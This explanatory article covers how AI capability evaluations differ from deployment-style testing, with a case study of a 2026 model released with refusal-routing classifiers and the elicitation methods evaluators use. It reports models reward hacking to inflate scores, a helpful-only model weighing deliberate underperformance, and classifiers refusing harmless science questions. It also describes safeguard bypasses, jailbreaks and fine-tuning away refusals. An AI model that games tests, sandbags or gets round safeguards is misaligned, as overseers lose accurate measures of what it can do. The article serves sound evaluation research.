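# Capability evaluation and deployment-style testing of AI systems, and the access evaluators need

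## What does a capability evaluation ask that ordinary use does not?

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do when the tester tries to get its best performance. Most of the models tested are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Many now also act as agents, running programs, searching the web and carrying out tasks with many steps. The companies that build the models, government institutes and independent organisations all run these evaluations, often to find out whether a model could give serious help with something dangerous, such as breaking into computer networks or making a biological weapon. Ordinary use shows only what people get from the product as sold, which can be much less than the underlying model can do.

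Capability is what a model can do under a setup that brings out its strongest performance within a stated budget, while propensity is what it tends to do in given conditions. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) draws much the same contrast between "can do" and "tends to do". Deployment-style testing examines the product as users receive it, with default settings, ordinary prompts and safeguards. Safeguards are measures that keep a model from helping with certain requests. They include refusal training, filters, monitors and fallback, in which a weaker model answers a flagged request instead of the model the user asked.

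Elicitation is evaluators' term for drawing out a model's capabilities. It can involve better prompts, tools, repeated attempts, larger budgets or further training. Much of the work goes into the harness, the software that supplies a model's prompts, tools, memory and retries. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, uses the term a little more loosely. In its usage, elicitation can aim for whatever level of ability matters for the question, even if that is below the upper limit. Evaluators measuring typical performance still need some elicitation, because a clumsy prompt would spoil the result.

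### One task, tested three ways

A buffer overflow is a common software flaw in which a program writes more data to a block of memory than the block can hold. An attacker can use the excess data to take control of the machine.

To test capability, an evaluator puts a program with a security flaw, along with its source code, in a sealed environment. The evaluator uses a version of the model that does not refuse, gives it a debugger, lets it write and run its own code, and allows it perhaps fifty attempts. The model succeeds if it produces an input that triggers the flaw. To test propensity, the evaluator gives the model some other job on the same program, such as adding a feature, and observes what it does when it comes across the flaw. The model might report the flaw, ignore it, or exploit it as a shortcut. The evaluator measures how often each behaviour occurs, and a model that can exploit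 the flaw may never do so. A deployment-style tester opens the product on an ordinary subscription, pastes in the code and asks whether anything is wrong with it. The model may give a good answer or a vague one, and it may refuse to write working attack code.

A little notation makes the difference exact. Let s stand for a setup, meaning everything the tester or user brings: the prompt, the harness, the number of attempts, whether safeguards are on. Let ψ(s) be the score the model would get on the task, on average, over many runs under s. The symbol comes from Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, who uses it for a system's expected score on a task. Capability within a budget B is the highest such score:

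C(B) = max ψ(s), over all setups s that cost no more than B.

Deployment performance is an average, in which p(s) is the share of use that happens under each setup:

D = Σ p(s) × ψ(s).

An average cannot exceed the largest value in it, so D can never be higher than C(B) as long as the budget covers every setup that users have, but it can be much lower. Suppose 90% of users type a plain question and succeed 5% of the time, 9% write a careful prompt and succeed 20% of the time, and 1% build a proper harness and succeed 71% of the time. Then D is about 7% and C is 71%. The 7% figure is useful to a software company that wants to know what its staff will get out of the product, but nearly useless to anyone worried about attackers, because the attackers are in the last 1%. Propensity is the probability of a given behaviour under one fixed s, so it involves no maximum.

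Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, recount that GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, exploited 5% of the buffer overflows in one benchmark. With a better harness, they write, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts.

### Why one test gives only a lower bound

Any single test measures ψ at one setup, and ψ(s) is at most C(B). A success proves that the model can do the task, provided it did not cheat, had not seen the answer and was not merely lucky, while a failure proves only that this setup did not work. If a model fails all 100 attempts, its success rate under that setup is below about 3% with 95% confidence, but this bound does not apply to setups that nobody tried. Even a 3% success rate can matter, because an attacker who can easily check each result and has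 100 tries will succeed at least once about 95% of the time.

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) describes this one-sidedness as well known and gives a formal reason for it, based on which inputs an agent can tell apart. A model that can tell flawed code from sound code can always hide this by giving both the same reply. A model that cannot tell them apart has to give both the same reply, so a grader who knows the difference will catch it once both have come up. Mahran proves from this that a model that can make every distinction its evaluator makes, and others too, can pass as the evaluator's equal. A pass therefore puts a lower bound on what the model can tell apart, but no upper bound. The proof is limited because telling inputs apart is necessary but not sufficient for most tasks, and because the theory assumes the model can work out which replies would hide its ability.

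A decision about safety usually needs an upper bound on what a model can do. A developer who wants to release a model without special protections has to argue that it lacks the harmful capability. Google DeepMind's strategy paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), calls this an "inability" case and bases it on the results of dangerous capability evaluations. But a low score supports such a case only if nobody else could get much better results from the same model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, judges that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability.

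Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines a capability evaluation as one that produces an upper bound on how badly a model could score on some measure of risk in a particular deployment. This bound is relative to an adversary. Testers stand in for the people who might misuse the model, and the bound holds if the testers are more capable than those people. For example, a team of 100 full-time contractors is probably larger and more skilled than the likely pool of lone-wolf terrorists. Barnett and Thiergart accept this in principle for misuse but doubt it in practice, because evaluators overlook routes to harm, a hostile state may be more skilled than they are, and attackers start on nearly the same footing if the model's weights leak. They see no such bound when the danger is a model acting on its own, since the model might use abilities that no human tester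 managed to draw out.

For misuse, the relative bound seems the right approach, though it has to be stated for a particular adversary. It also goes out of date, because better harnesses keep appearing and a model that was safe under last year's tools may not be under next year's. *Safety Cases* (2024) therefore asks developers who argue from inability to show a large margin of safety. Even for GPT-2, a 2018–19 model that is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, the paper finds it difficult to rule out that later additions could make a system dangerous. A clean result still has value. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that, above a certain rate of harm, a clean result on a benchmark of modest size shifts belief toward safety by a factor the laboratory can state before it runs the test.

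### What pushes a score down or up

A model can score below its actual capability for several reasons. Safeguards may block or reroute the request, so that the tester measures the refusal. Elicitation may be weak because the tester uses the wrong harness or too small a budget. The task may be broken, with a missing file or a grader that rejects correct answers. The model may deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also warns that a hosting company may serve a degraded version of the model, such as a compressed copy or one with a misconfigured template, and that the total score alone may not reveal this.

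A score can also overstate capability. The questions or answers may have been in the training data, or the model may find them online during the test. The model may also earn credit by exploiting a loophole in the task or the scoring (reward hacking). OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a case from METR, an independent evaluation organisation that measures models by the length of the tasks they can complete, based on how long those tasks would take a human. GPT-5.4 at first appeared to manage tasks of roughly 13 hours, but human reviewers found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, and excluding them reduced the estimate to about 6 hours. A score can therefore be treated as a lower bound on capability only after evaluators have checked for these problems and corrected for them, so reading the transcripts is part of the measurement.

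OpenAI also sorts evaluators' claims into three kinds and asks for a different setup for each. A capability claim needs the strongest credible setup, with the tools and budget a capable user would reasonably have. If the score is still rising when the budget runs out, evaluators should report it as a lower bound. A claim about safeguards needs a test of the safeguards as configured against the strongest credible attack by the relevant kind of adversary. A comparison between two models needs the same tasks, scoring, budget, and harness or set of harnesses for both.

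A result of one kind can be misread as a result of another. If model A finds more software flaws than model B in a shared harness, A may well be better, but the harness may suit neither model, in which case the scores understate both. If a product refuses to write an exploit, its safeguards held against that request, but the refusal doesn't show whether the model could have written the exploit. OpenAI has a stake in how outsiders test its models, and it asks evaluators to include its own agent software, Codex, as a baseline. The division between kinds of result is still sound, but it does not cover propensity. OpenAI says in a footnote that it does not try to settle how third parties should evaluate claims about propensity.

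### Scores, abilities and tendencies

Defining capability as a highest score has a weakness, because a score depends on how hard the test is. Burden distinguishes performance-oriented evaluation, which reports how well a system did on a particular test, from capability-oriented evaluation, which tries to infer the underlying ability. In his example of a system that solves mazes, a performance-oriented report gives the percentage solved, but a score of 80% may reflect a strong system or a trivial test. A capability-oriented report might give the largest maze the system can reliably solve, and adding easy mazes to the test should not change that figure. Burden uses "capability" to mean a hidden trait, whereas C(B) is still a score on a stated task. A good safety evaluation needs both strong elicitation and tasks whose difficulty the evaluator understands.

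The usual way to infer such a trait comes from the design of exams. The chance of success on a question is modelled as

P = σ(a(θ − b)),

where θ is the system's ability, b the difficulty of the question, a the sharpness of the change from failure to success, and σ a curve that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. When ability equals difficulty the chance is one half, and more ability always helps.

Propensities do not behave like that. Offer an agent $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 or a 1% chance of $500. The middle option is worth most on average ($15, against $10 and $5). A timid agent takes the sure $10 and a reckless one goes for the $500, so both too much and too little caution lead to the wrong choice. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, who present the first formal framework for measuring AI propensities, therefore multiply two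 of these curves, one rising and one falling:

P = A × σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ)).

Here θ is the strength of the tendency, l and u are the lower and upper ends of an "ideal band", and A scales the peak to 1. When u is infinite, the formula reduces to the one for capability.

They used written instructions to steer language models from a strong bias in one direction to a strong bias in the other, and the measured tendency mostly moved as instructed. They then tried to predict which questions a model would get right. Adding propensities to a list of 18 capability demands improved the predictions slightly, by about 0.02 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On six existing benchmarks, the gain was 0.019 when the predictor was tested on a benchmark it had not trained on, and practically nothing otherwise. The effect is real but small, and much of the evidence comes from models instructed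 to be biased. Romero and colleagues have since extended the method to 28 propensities, including risk aversion, altruism and need for power. The scales are still rough. In a check on the new questions, a second language model recovered the intended band exactly for 30.5% of them, and to within one step at both ends for 83.2%.

### Who needs which result

Developers and regulators use capability evaluations to decide whether a system is safe to deploy, and adopters use them to judge whether it can automate a particular task, as Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) note in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*. In Shah and colleagues' account, developers run capability evaluations to determine whether protections are necessary, and attack the protected system to determine whether those protections are sufficient. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation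 for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), companies that sign the EU's AI Code of Practice must use elicitation that matches both the abilities of potential misusers and the model's expected use.

A buyer mostly needs deployment-style testing. A firm choosing an assistant for its customers will get the product with its refusals, default settings and one attempt per question, so a result based on the best of fifty attempts in a custom harness would mislead it. The firm also needs to know how often the product fails. Casper and Mindermann point to consistent gaps between what agents appear able to do on benchmarks and the real tasks they perform reliably. The US standards agency NIST has drafted guidance on benchmark tests that is meant partly to inform purchasing. It also runs a programme called ARIA, which assesses systems across varied real-world conditions and combines expert annotation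 with feedback from human testers, according to GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*.

Some harms also come from how a product interacts with its users. Casper and Mindermann recount that in April 2025, OpenAI's evaluations reportedly missed that GPT-4o had become so sycophantic that it affirmed unhealthy behaviour in some users, including self-harm. A test of the model's greatest abilities would not have been designed to detect this.

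Testing safeguards is the other case that requires the product itself. The tester leaves the safeguards on, since there is no way to tell whether they work when they are off, and changes only the user, from an ordinary customer to a determined attacker. In one large competition of this kind, participants found more than 60,000 exploits against the safeguards of 19 deployed AI systems.

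## Why is testing the public version of a model not enough?

Claude Fable 5, which the AI company Anthropic released in June 2026, is the clearest case so far of safeguards interfering with a capability test. Independent evaluators ran their usual benchmarks on it, found that it would not answer many of the questions, and chose different ways to score the unanswered ones.

### Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

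On 9 June Anthropic announced two versions of one model, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Both have the same weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model responds, according to Anthropic's accompanying technical and safety report, the *System Card* (2026). Anthropic released Mythos 5 only to a few vetted partners, beginning with organisations that defend critical software. It put Fable 5 on general sale with extra classifiers, programs that scan each request for restricted subjects, including cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training a rival model on another model's answers).

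Anthropic handled flagged requests differently depending on how they arrived. In its own apps, a flagged request fell back to the older Claude Opus 4.8, which answered in Fable's place, and the user saw a notice. Through the API, which most evaluators use, Anthropic blocked the request and returned a reason, unless the customer had turned on fallback. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, fallback was automatic and the only trace was a separate log entry, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch. An evaluator who did not search the logs would have credited Fable with Opus's answers.

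Fable still handled requests about frontier AI development, such as building the systems that train large language models or designing AI chips, but Anthropic weakened the model's help without notifying the user. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original system card passage, which lists methods including altering the prompt, steering the model's internal activity while it runs, and a light form of fine-tuning. Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

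The limits could affect an evaluator far more often than that estimate suggests. The share is tiny because few people do this kind of work, but a benchmark of frontier AI research consists almost entirely of it and could trigger the limits on most tasks. The evaluator would then see a low score, with no refusal or log entry to explain it, and could not tell whether the model had been deliberately weakened or lacked the ability.

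AI researchers objected within hours. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports protests from open-model researchers, former Anthropic employees and people who usually side with the company on safety. By 11 June Anthropic had apologised and announced that these requests would fall back visibly to Opus 4.8, like those on cybersecurity and biology. It said it had chosen invisible limits for speed, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. Users can probe a visible safeguard for weak points, so it has to be robust, which takes time. An invisible one can be narrower and catch fewer innocent requests.

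The reversal removed these limits, but any developer can still use the technique. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* points out that a company can switch such changes on and off quickly, without retraining the model, and could in theory aim them at a single person. Outsiders would find the changes very hard to notice. Anthropic described its limits in the system card, but an evaluator has little protection against a developer that doesn't disclose such limits.

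Anthropic then suspended access to Fable for all customers. It announced on 12 June that the US government had ordered it to keep the model from all foreign nationals, including its own foreign staff in the United States, and that it could comply only with a full suspension. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #75*, the order reportedly followed warnings that Amazon researchers had found a way past safeguards meant to block certain cyber abilities. Anthropic restored access on 1 July (Lutkus 2026, *If You Work in Law, Healthcare, or Finance, Read This*).

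Fable 5 came back under the same name but with a new cybersecurity classifier. Mercor, a company that tests models on professional work, reran its software engineering benchmark and got 54.8%, roughly 10 points below the June result. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports that almost all of the drop came from one kind of task, finding faults from the records of a running system, where the score fell from 69.67% to 50.33%. Scores on tasks that involved connecting software fell by two points, and those on a separate test of legal, banking and consulting work hardly changed. Mercor attributes the pattern to the classifier, which flags harmless debugging requests more often and hands them to Opus 4.8. Anyone who compared the June and July scores without knowing this would have concluded that the model had become worse at debugging.

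Later versions were released on similar terms. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 (from November 2026) as available to all commercial customers, directly and through three cloud platforms. The matching Mythos versions go only to approved partners. Anthropic keeps prompts and answers for at least 30 days by default. Eligible businesses can get a temporary exemption from this retention rule, but the classifiers still apply to all traffic. A tester who signs up can therefore test Fable 5.2 with its safeguards on but has no ordinary way to test the same model without them. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has adapted its testing software, Inspect, which now lets a tester name a fallback model in advance and records which policy area triggered a refusal.

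### How four evaluators scored it

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that ranks models on a composite of ten benchmarks, tested Fable 5 before release with fallback on, and Opus 4.8 took over on about 8% of tasks. The score of 64.9 was the highest on the company's index, but it partly reflected Opus 4.8's performance. The fallback rate varied by subject: it was 2% on the company's own test of real-world office work and 9% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions.

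Blending the two models made little difference on that exam. Fable scored 53% with fallback, and Opus 4.8 alone scored about 46%. If Opus did as well as usual on the 9% of questions it took over, it contributed about four points. Fable then earned the other 49 points on the remaining 91% of questions, a success rate of about 54%. When few tasks are rerouted and the older model is nearly as good, the composite score is a fair guide to the newer model's own performance.

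Vals AI, which tests models on legal, financial, coding and academic work, met so many refusals from Claude Fable 5 on biology and cybersecurity that it used Opus 4.8 as a fallback. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) lists GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, among the benchmarks mainly affected. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Vals also published a second set of scores that counted every refusal as a failure. Fable's overall index fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%, but its GPQA Diamond score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, and its rank on that test dropped from second to 94th. An average over many benchmarks can therefore hide how often safeguards make a model refuse questions in one subject.

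Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks co-led by UC Berkeley's RDI centre, used its logs to separate the tasks Fable handled alone from those on which Opus 4.8 stepped in. About 35% of tasks triggered a refusal. Fable passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone, against 23.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in its own harness and 15.8% for Opus 4.8. The pass rate was 17.6% where Opus had stepped in and 22.0% overall. If 35% of tasks had been diverted to Opus, the overall rate would have been about 21%, so the evaluators probably counted refusals and diversions differently.

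Long tasks give a classifier more chances to raise a flag, which partly explains why the rate was so much higher here than the under 5% of sessions that Anthropic reported for ordinary use. If each step of a task had a 1% chance of triggering a flag, independently of the others, a 40-step task would have a one-in-three chance of being interrupted at least once. The subject of the task also affects the rate. LatchBio, which tested Fable 5.1 on the analysis of biological data, found that on most of its benchmarks the majority of refusals came after the model had begun to work. The model had typically run four commands before it was blocked. A tester who counts only refusals of the opening request would miss these later refusals.

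ARC Prize, a nonprofit that tests abstract reasoning, at first declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because prompts would be retained for 30 days, not because of the classifiers. It requires companies to keep none of the data from its tests, since leaked questions can end up in training and spoil later scores. It offered to publish results once it could test without handing over the questions. ARC Prize's *Results* now includes Fable 5, at 98.5% on its first benchmark and 89.2% on its second, so Anthropic presumably agreed to suitable terms.

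### What the scores leave out

A little algebra shows what each policy measures. Suppose the classifiers flag a share r of the tasks. Let x be the new model's success rate on the tasks it answers, and y the older model's success rate on the flagged ones. Then

score with fallback = (1 − r)x + ry

score with refusals as failures = (1 − r)x

score on untouched tasks only = x.

The capability score would be (1 − r)x + rz, where z is the new model's success rate on the flagged tasks. The new model never attempted those tasks, so z cannot be determined from the three scores or the logs.

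If both GPQA Diamond scores come from the same run, the difference between them, 37.6% of all questions, is the share that Fable refused and Opus 4.8 then answered correctly. Fable therefore refused at least 37.6% of the questions, and at most 44.4%, because it answered 55.56% correctly itself. Since it attempted at most 62.4% of the questions, it was right on at least 89% of those it attempted. Its fall to 94th place is therefore almost no evidence of how much science it knows.

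Here the fallback score was probably close to the true one. The blogger thezvi's post *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* gives Anthropic's own GPQA Diamond score as 94%, less than a point above what Vals measured. But the scores matched this closely because Opus 4.8 is almost as good at those questions. The same post lists ProgramBench, a programming benchmark on which Mythos 5 scored between 84% and 93% and Opus 4.8 between 79% and 88%. Fable's classifiers block ProgramBench tasks, so a tester with fallback on would get Opus 4.8's score under the new model's name.

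The uncertainty can be wide, as it is for Fable 5.1. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports two sets of results, one with two older models as fallbacks and one that counts every task that used a fallback as a failure.

| Benchmark | Fallback answers counted | Fallback-assisted tasks scored as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Vals Index | 67.87% | 66.85% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 85.02% | 79.03% |
| Legal Research Bench | 55.29% | 54.33% |
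| Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark | 6.67% | 5.83% |
| SRE Bench | 22.90% | 10.69% |

On SRE Bench, the older models helped with 195 of the 262 tasks. The percentages correspond to 60 successes, 28 of which Fable achieved alone. It therefore passed 42% of the 67 tasks it handled by itself, while the pass rate on fallback-assisted tasks was 16%. If Fable 5.1 could do the flagged tasks as well as the others, its capability score would be 42%, nearly twice the published figure. But the flagged tasks may be harder, and evaluators can't check this using the public version.

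### Is the missing score the evaluators' concern?

One answer is that evaluators should score what the developer sells. Anthropic chose the classifiers, and it acknowledges that it put coverage ahead of precision so that it could launch Fable sooner. If Fable then ranks lower on a leaderboard because it refuses harmless science questions, a scientist choosing an assistant has learned something true and useful. The low score also gives Anthropic a reason to improve the classifiers, and evaluators weaken that reason if they substitute Opus's answers or leave out the refused questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* takes a similar position. It argues that how much of Fable's capability users receive matters more than how capable the model is, and that evaluators should report what a developer using the model can count on in practice.

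Testing the public version is enough for buyers, but not for governments, safety researchers and others who rely on evaluations for early warning, because developers are most likely to block a new model's most worrying abilities. Anthropic found Mythos 5 far ahead of Opus 4.8 in exploit development. It also reported that the public version, Fable 5, performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks, because classifiers send those tasks to Opus 4.8. A tester with access only to Fable 5 would have found no advance in cyber ability, even though Anthropic considered the underlying weights its most capable yet in that field.

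The case against relying on tests of the public version is even stronger when the developer uses the unrestricted model internally. Anthropic's staff used Mythos 5 extensively before its release, and the company drew on that experience in June when it judged that the model was not close to replacing its own researchers. Outsiders could not repeat this with Fable, which either weakened or rerouted help with frontier AI development. Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast AI, complained in Goldman's report that Anthropic was allowing itself to use its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else. Whether or not the restriction is wise, it creates a measurement problem. If a model were speeding up AI research inside a company, public scores could stay flat, and the people with the most to gain from the speed-up would hold the evidence.

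Outside testing still has some use in this area. In September Vals AI ran Fable 5.1 on five tasks in which a model does language-model research on its own, and it came first with 35.03%, ahead of Claude Opus 5 at 32.10%. Anthropic describes its restriction as narrow and aimed at building frontier models, and a good deal of related research evidently gets through. But the score came without a count of fallback-assisted tasks, and it is only a lower bound on what the system can do. A regulator who wanted to know how close such models are to replacing researchers would still need access to the version that the developer's own researchers use.

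### Why developers test a helpful-only model

Even Mythos 5 is unsuitable for some capability tests, because lifting the classifiers does not undo refusal training. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1, the successor to Mythos 5, refused malicious coding requests about as often as other recent Claude models. For tests of dangerous abilities, developers therefore also keep a helpful-only version, which isn't trained to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 defines a helpful-only model as a version without any safeguards.

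The first reason to test a model without its safeguards is that safeguards fail. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, an article from the research organisation FAR.AI, that nobody can prepare for a successful attack unless someone has already measured what the model can do without them. The danger of a jailbreak, a prompt or technique that defeats the safeguards, depends on the abilities it gives access to. The suspension of Fable illustrates this. Anthropic replied to the government that probably no developer can yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, and that Fable's safeguards were much more effective than any previously deployed. The Center for AI Safety pointed out in response that Anthropic itself had judged the version without safeguards too great a cyber risk for public release. If a jailbreak gives access to much of that version's ability,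 the public product carries much of its risk. A score for Fable with its safeguards working cannot settle how serious a given jailbreak is, but a score for the unrestricted model at least indicates how serious one could be.

An attacker may also be able to remove the safeguards rather than get round them. Some developers let customers fine-tune a model on their own examples, and a customer can use this to train the model to stop refusing. If a developer publishes the weights, anyone with enough computing power can do the same, and can also leave out any separate filters. If an evaluator tests only the version of such a model that refuses, the results may not hold once users remove the refusals.

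Some users have an arrangement with the developer to use a model without its safeguards. In June Anthropic was extending access to its Mythos models to about 150 more organisations, and setting up a programme to give vetted biologists the abilities that Fable withholds. Such exemptions are sensible, because defenders and medical researchers have good uses for these abilities, but each one gives more people access to the stronger model. The developer needs to know what that model can do without safeguards to decide whom to exempt and how closely to monitor them.

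Stealing a model's weights would remove every safeguard that runs outside them. Fable's classifiers, for example, run on Anthropic's systems and would not be part of a stolen copy. The thief could then fine-tune away any remaining refusals. Anthropic thinks a highly sophisticated and well-resourced state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of reaching Mythos 5's unrestricted biological abilities, for instance by stealing the weights, but it does not believe such states are prioritizing the attempt.

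Even if the safeguards never failed, testing the model without them would still matter, because developers use capability results to decide which safeguards to build. Anthropic had six biologists with doctorates, three plant disease specialists and three general microbiologists, use Mythos 5 to design a defence of crops against a hypothetical engineered fungus. Each was paired with an expert in using language models. Two of the three generalist teams did better than all of the specialist teams, and graders estimated that the plans, which took 16 hours, would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. Although the sample was small, Anthropic considered this its strongest single piece of evidence on whether the model could stand in for rare expertise in designing new biological weapons. It concluded that Mythos 5 fell short of that threshold, though less clearly than earlier models, and restricted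 frontier biology in Fable as a precaution. If the teams had used Fable instead, much of their work might have gone to Opus 4.8, leaving Anthropic with little evidence on whether it needed the restriction.

### The objection that nobody can use that model

*Claude's Benchmark Problems* raises the fair objection that a score taken without the classifiers describes a version of Fable the public cannot reach, so it would not settle how good Fable is. Advertising the product with this unrestricted score, or printing it on a leaderboard without a label, would mislead people.

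However, this objection doesn't justify skipping the measurement, because the public is not the only group that matters. Approved partners and the developer's staff have the model without its classifiers, and a successful attacker gets some or all of the same access without permission. The article also notes that scores taken with the classifiers on can change, because Anthropic can adjust the classifiers at any time. Fable's debugging score moved by 19 points in this way within weeks. Anthropic can also loosen its safeguards. Opus 5 launched in July with the same cyber safeguards as Fable 5, except that all users could now search source code for security flaws. A test of the unrestricted model stays valid through such changes, at least until better elicitation reveals more capability, and it gives the developer some idea in advance of which capabilities looser safeguards would make available.

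A capability score alone does not predict harm, because harm also depends on how well the safeguards hold. Evaluators have to measure how well the safeguards hold by testing the system with them in place.

### Reporting before and after safeguards

Bowen and colleagues propose that developers publish results from both pre-mitigation evaluations, which test for dangerous abilities before any safety measures are added, and post-mitigation evaluations, which test whether the finished product refuses harmful requests, including under attack. How much protection a model needs depends on what it could do if it didn't refuse. If it lacks the dangerous ability, the developer can relax its safeguards at little risk. If refusals are the only obstacle, safety depends on how hard they are to bypass and how secure the weights are.

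Bowen and colleagues illustrated the idea with four models that were already ageing by then. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated dangerous knowledge from chemistry questions mild enough not to trigger the filters. They then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make, and counted how often each model complied. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both scored between 70% and 75% on knowledge, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro also complied with fewer than 15%, and scored lower on knowledge, at 55% and 45%. A test of compliance alone would have made o1 look as safe as these two models, although the theft of its weights would matter more because it knows more. If only knowledge had been tested, o1 would have looked as worrying as GPT-4o. Bowen and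 colleagues say that their cut-offs of 60% for knowledge and 20% for compliance are arbitrary, and that the exercise is a demonstration rather than a safety assessment.

Their workaround has since become much less reliable. It depends on questions that reveal dangerous knowledge without triggering the filters, but Fable 5 refused more than a third of GPQA Diamond, an ordinary science test, and nearly every biology and cybersecurity question that Vals AI asked it. As classifiers grow broader, outsiders lose the ability to infer the first measurement from the public product. This strengthens the case for another of the article's recommendations, that government institutes should have access, under strict security, to models before safeguards are added.

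Reporting was patchy when Bowen and colleagues surveyed it in July 2025. They found that OpenAI had reported results both with and without safeguards for o1, while Google had reported only results with safeguards for Gemini 1.5. Anthropic had reported on "low-refusal" versions of its models without defining the term. Anthropic's 2026 system cards give considerably more detail. In the June card, Anthropic states for each test whether it used Mythos 5, to show underlying ability, or Fable 5, to show what the public gets. It used a helpful-only version for expert attacks on the model, trials of how much the model helps people plan chemical or biological weapons, and automated tests on known biological agents. It used the final Mythos 5 for automated tests on novel agents, where refusals were not a problem.

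The July card for Opus 5 describes a test of whether the model could run an online manipulation campaign on its own. The fully trained model refused, while the helpful-only version tried but fell well short of what an autonomous campaign would need. These results show that Opus 5's refusals were not masking an ability to run such a campaign. By September, however, the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation, although the company cautioned that the test relied on simulation and appeared saturated, meaning too easy to separate strong models.

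Helpful-only results also have weaknesses. Anthropic's June tests used an earlier training snapshot, which the company did not compare directly with the final Mythos 5, though it expected their dangerous abilities to be broadly similar. The helpful-only version also considered refusing or underperforming on a small fraction of the biology tasks, so removing refusal training does not guarantee full effort. Anthropic judged the effect too small to change its conclusions. Most of the results also come from the developer's own staff. Anthropic gives some external evaluators versions with harmlessness training, without it, or both, and those who receive both can measure for themselves how much of a low score comes from that training.

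## How hard must evaluators try before a low score means anything?

Even with its safeguards removed, a helpful-only model can fail a test because the tester gave it a clumsy harness, too few attempts or too small a budget. Its score then looks the same as that of a model that lacks the ability. Evaluators have a fairly settled procedure for avoiding this, but they have not agreed on how much effort is enough, and recent results suggest that many tests stop too early.

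### The procedure

The usual procedure comes from guidelines for capability elicitation that METR published in 2024. METR wanted a score that reflects what a model could do after a plausible amount of further improvement, without evaluators having to make all of that improvement first. Evaluators need two sets of tasks. They can change the prompts, tools and harness as often as they like on the development set, but they hold back the test set for the final score, because a harness tuned to particular tasks may do well only on those.

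Evaluators start by fine-tuning the model to follow instructions and use tools. They give it a command line, let it reason in writing, and add a way to handle tasks that exceed its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. They then run the development tasks, read the transcripts and sort the failures into three kinds.

| Kind of failure | Example | Treatment on the test set |
|---|---|---|
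| Spurious | The harness cuts off part of the instructions, or the model refuses on ethical grounds | Repair it and rerun, or count the run as a success |
| Real | The model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept | Leave it as a failure, after an honest attempt to fix it on the development set |
| Trade-off | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of budget | Repair it like a spurious failure, or fix it on the development set and accept the failures that remain |

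A spurious failure has a fix that works on almost any task, while the fix for a trade-off may help on one task and hurt on another. For example, a model that checks its work less will finish more long tasks but make more mistakes on delicate ones. Under these rules, a run that ended in a refusal can count as a success even though the model did nothing. This scoring is generous, but underrating a model in a safety test is usually worse than overrating it.

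Evaluators repeat this loop until no spurious failures remain and they have dealt with every major kind of failure, or with the five biggest if new kinds keep appearing. They then run the test set and record why each imperfect run fell short, so that an outsider can check how they classified the failures. A development score far above the test score suggests that they have overfitted the harness. Poor results on easy tasks suggest that the elicitation is faulty. If six runs of one task score 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10, the task itself may be ambiguous or prone to crashing.

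Finally, the evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to raise the score dramatically. METR suggests that another team later test this claim by trying to raise it. METR had not yet run a full evaluation by these rules, and called them "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only".

METR still does much of this. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff still use a small development set to choose a harness and fix spurious failures. They then run every test task six times, for about 1,000 runs in all, and check whether the model cheated and whether it had enough tokens (the word fragments that models read and write, which testers use to measure budgets). The process takes at least one or two weeks. The description does not mention fine-tuning, which was among the first steps in 2024.

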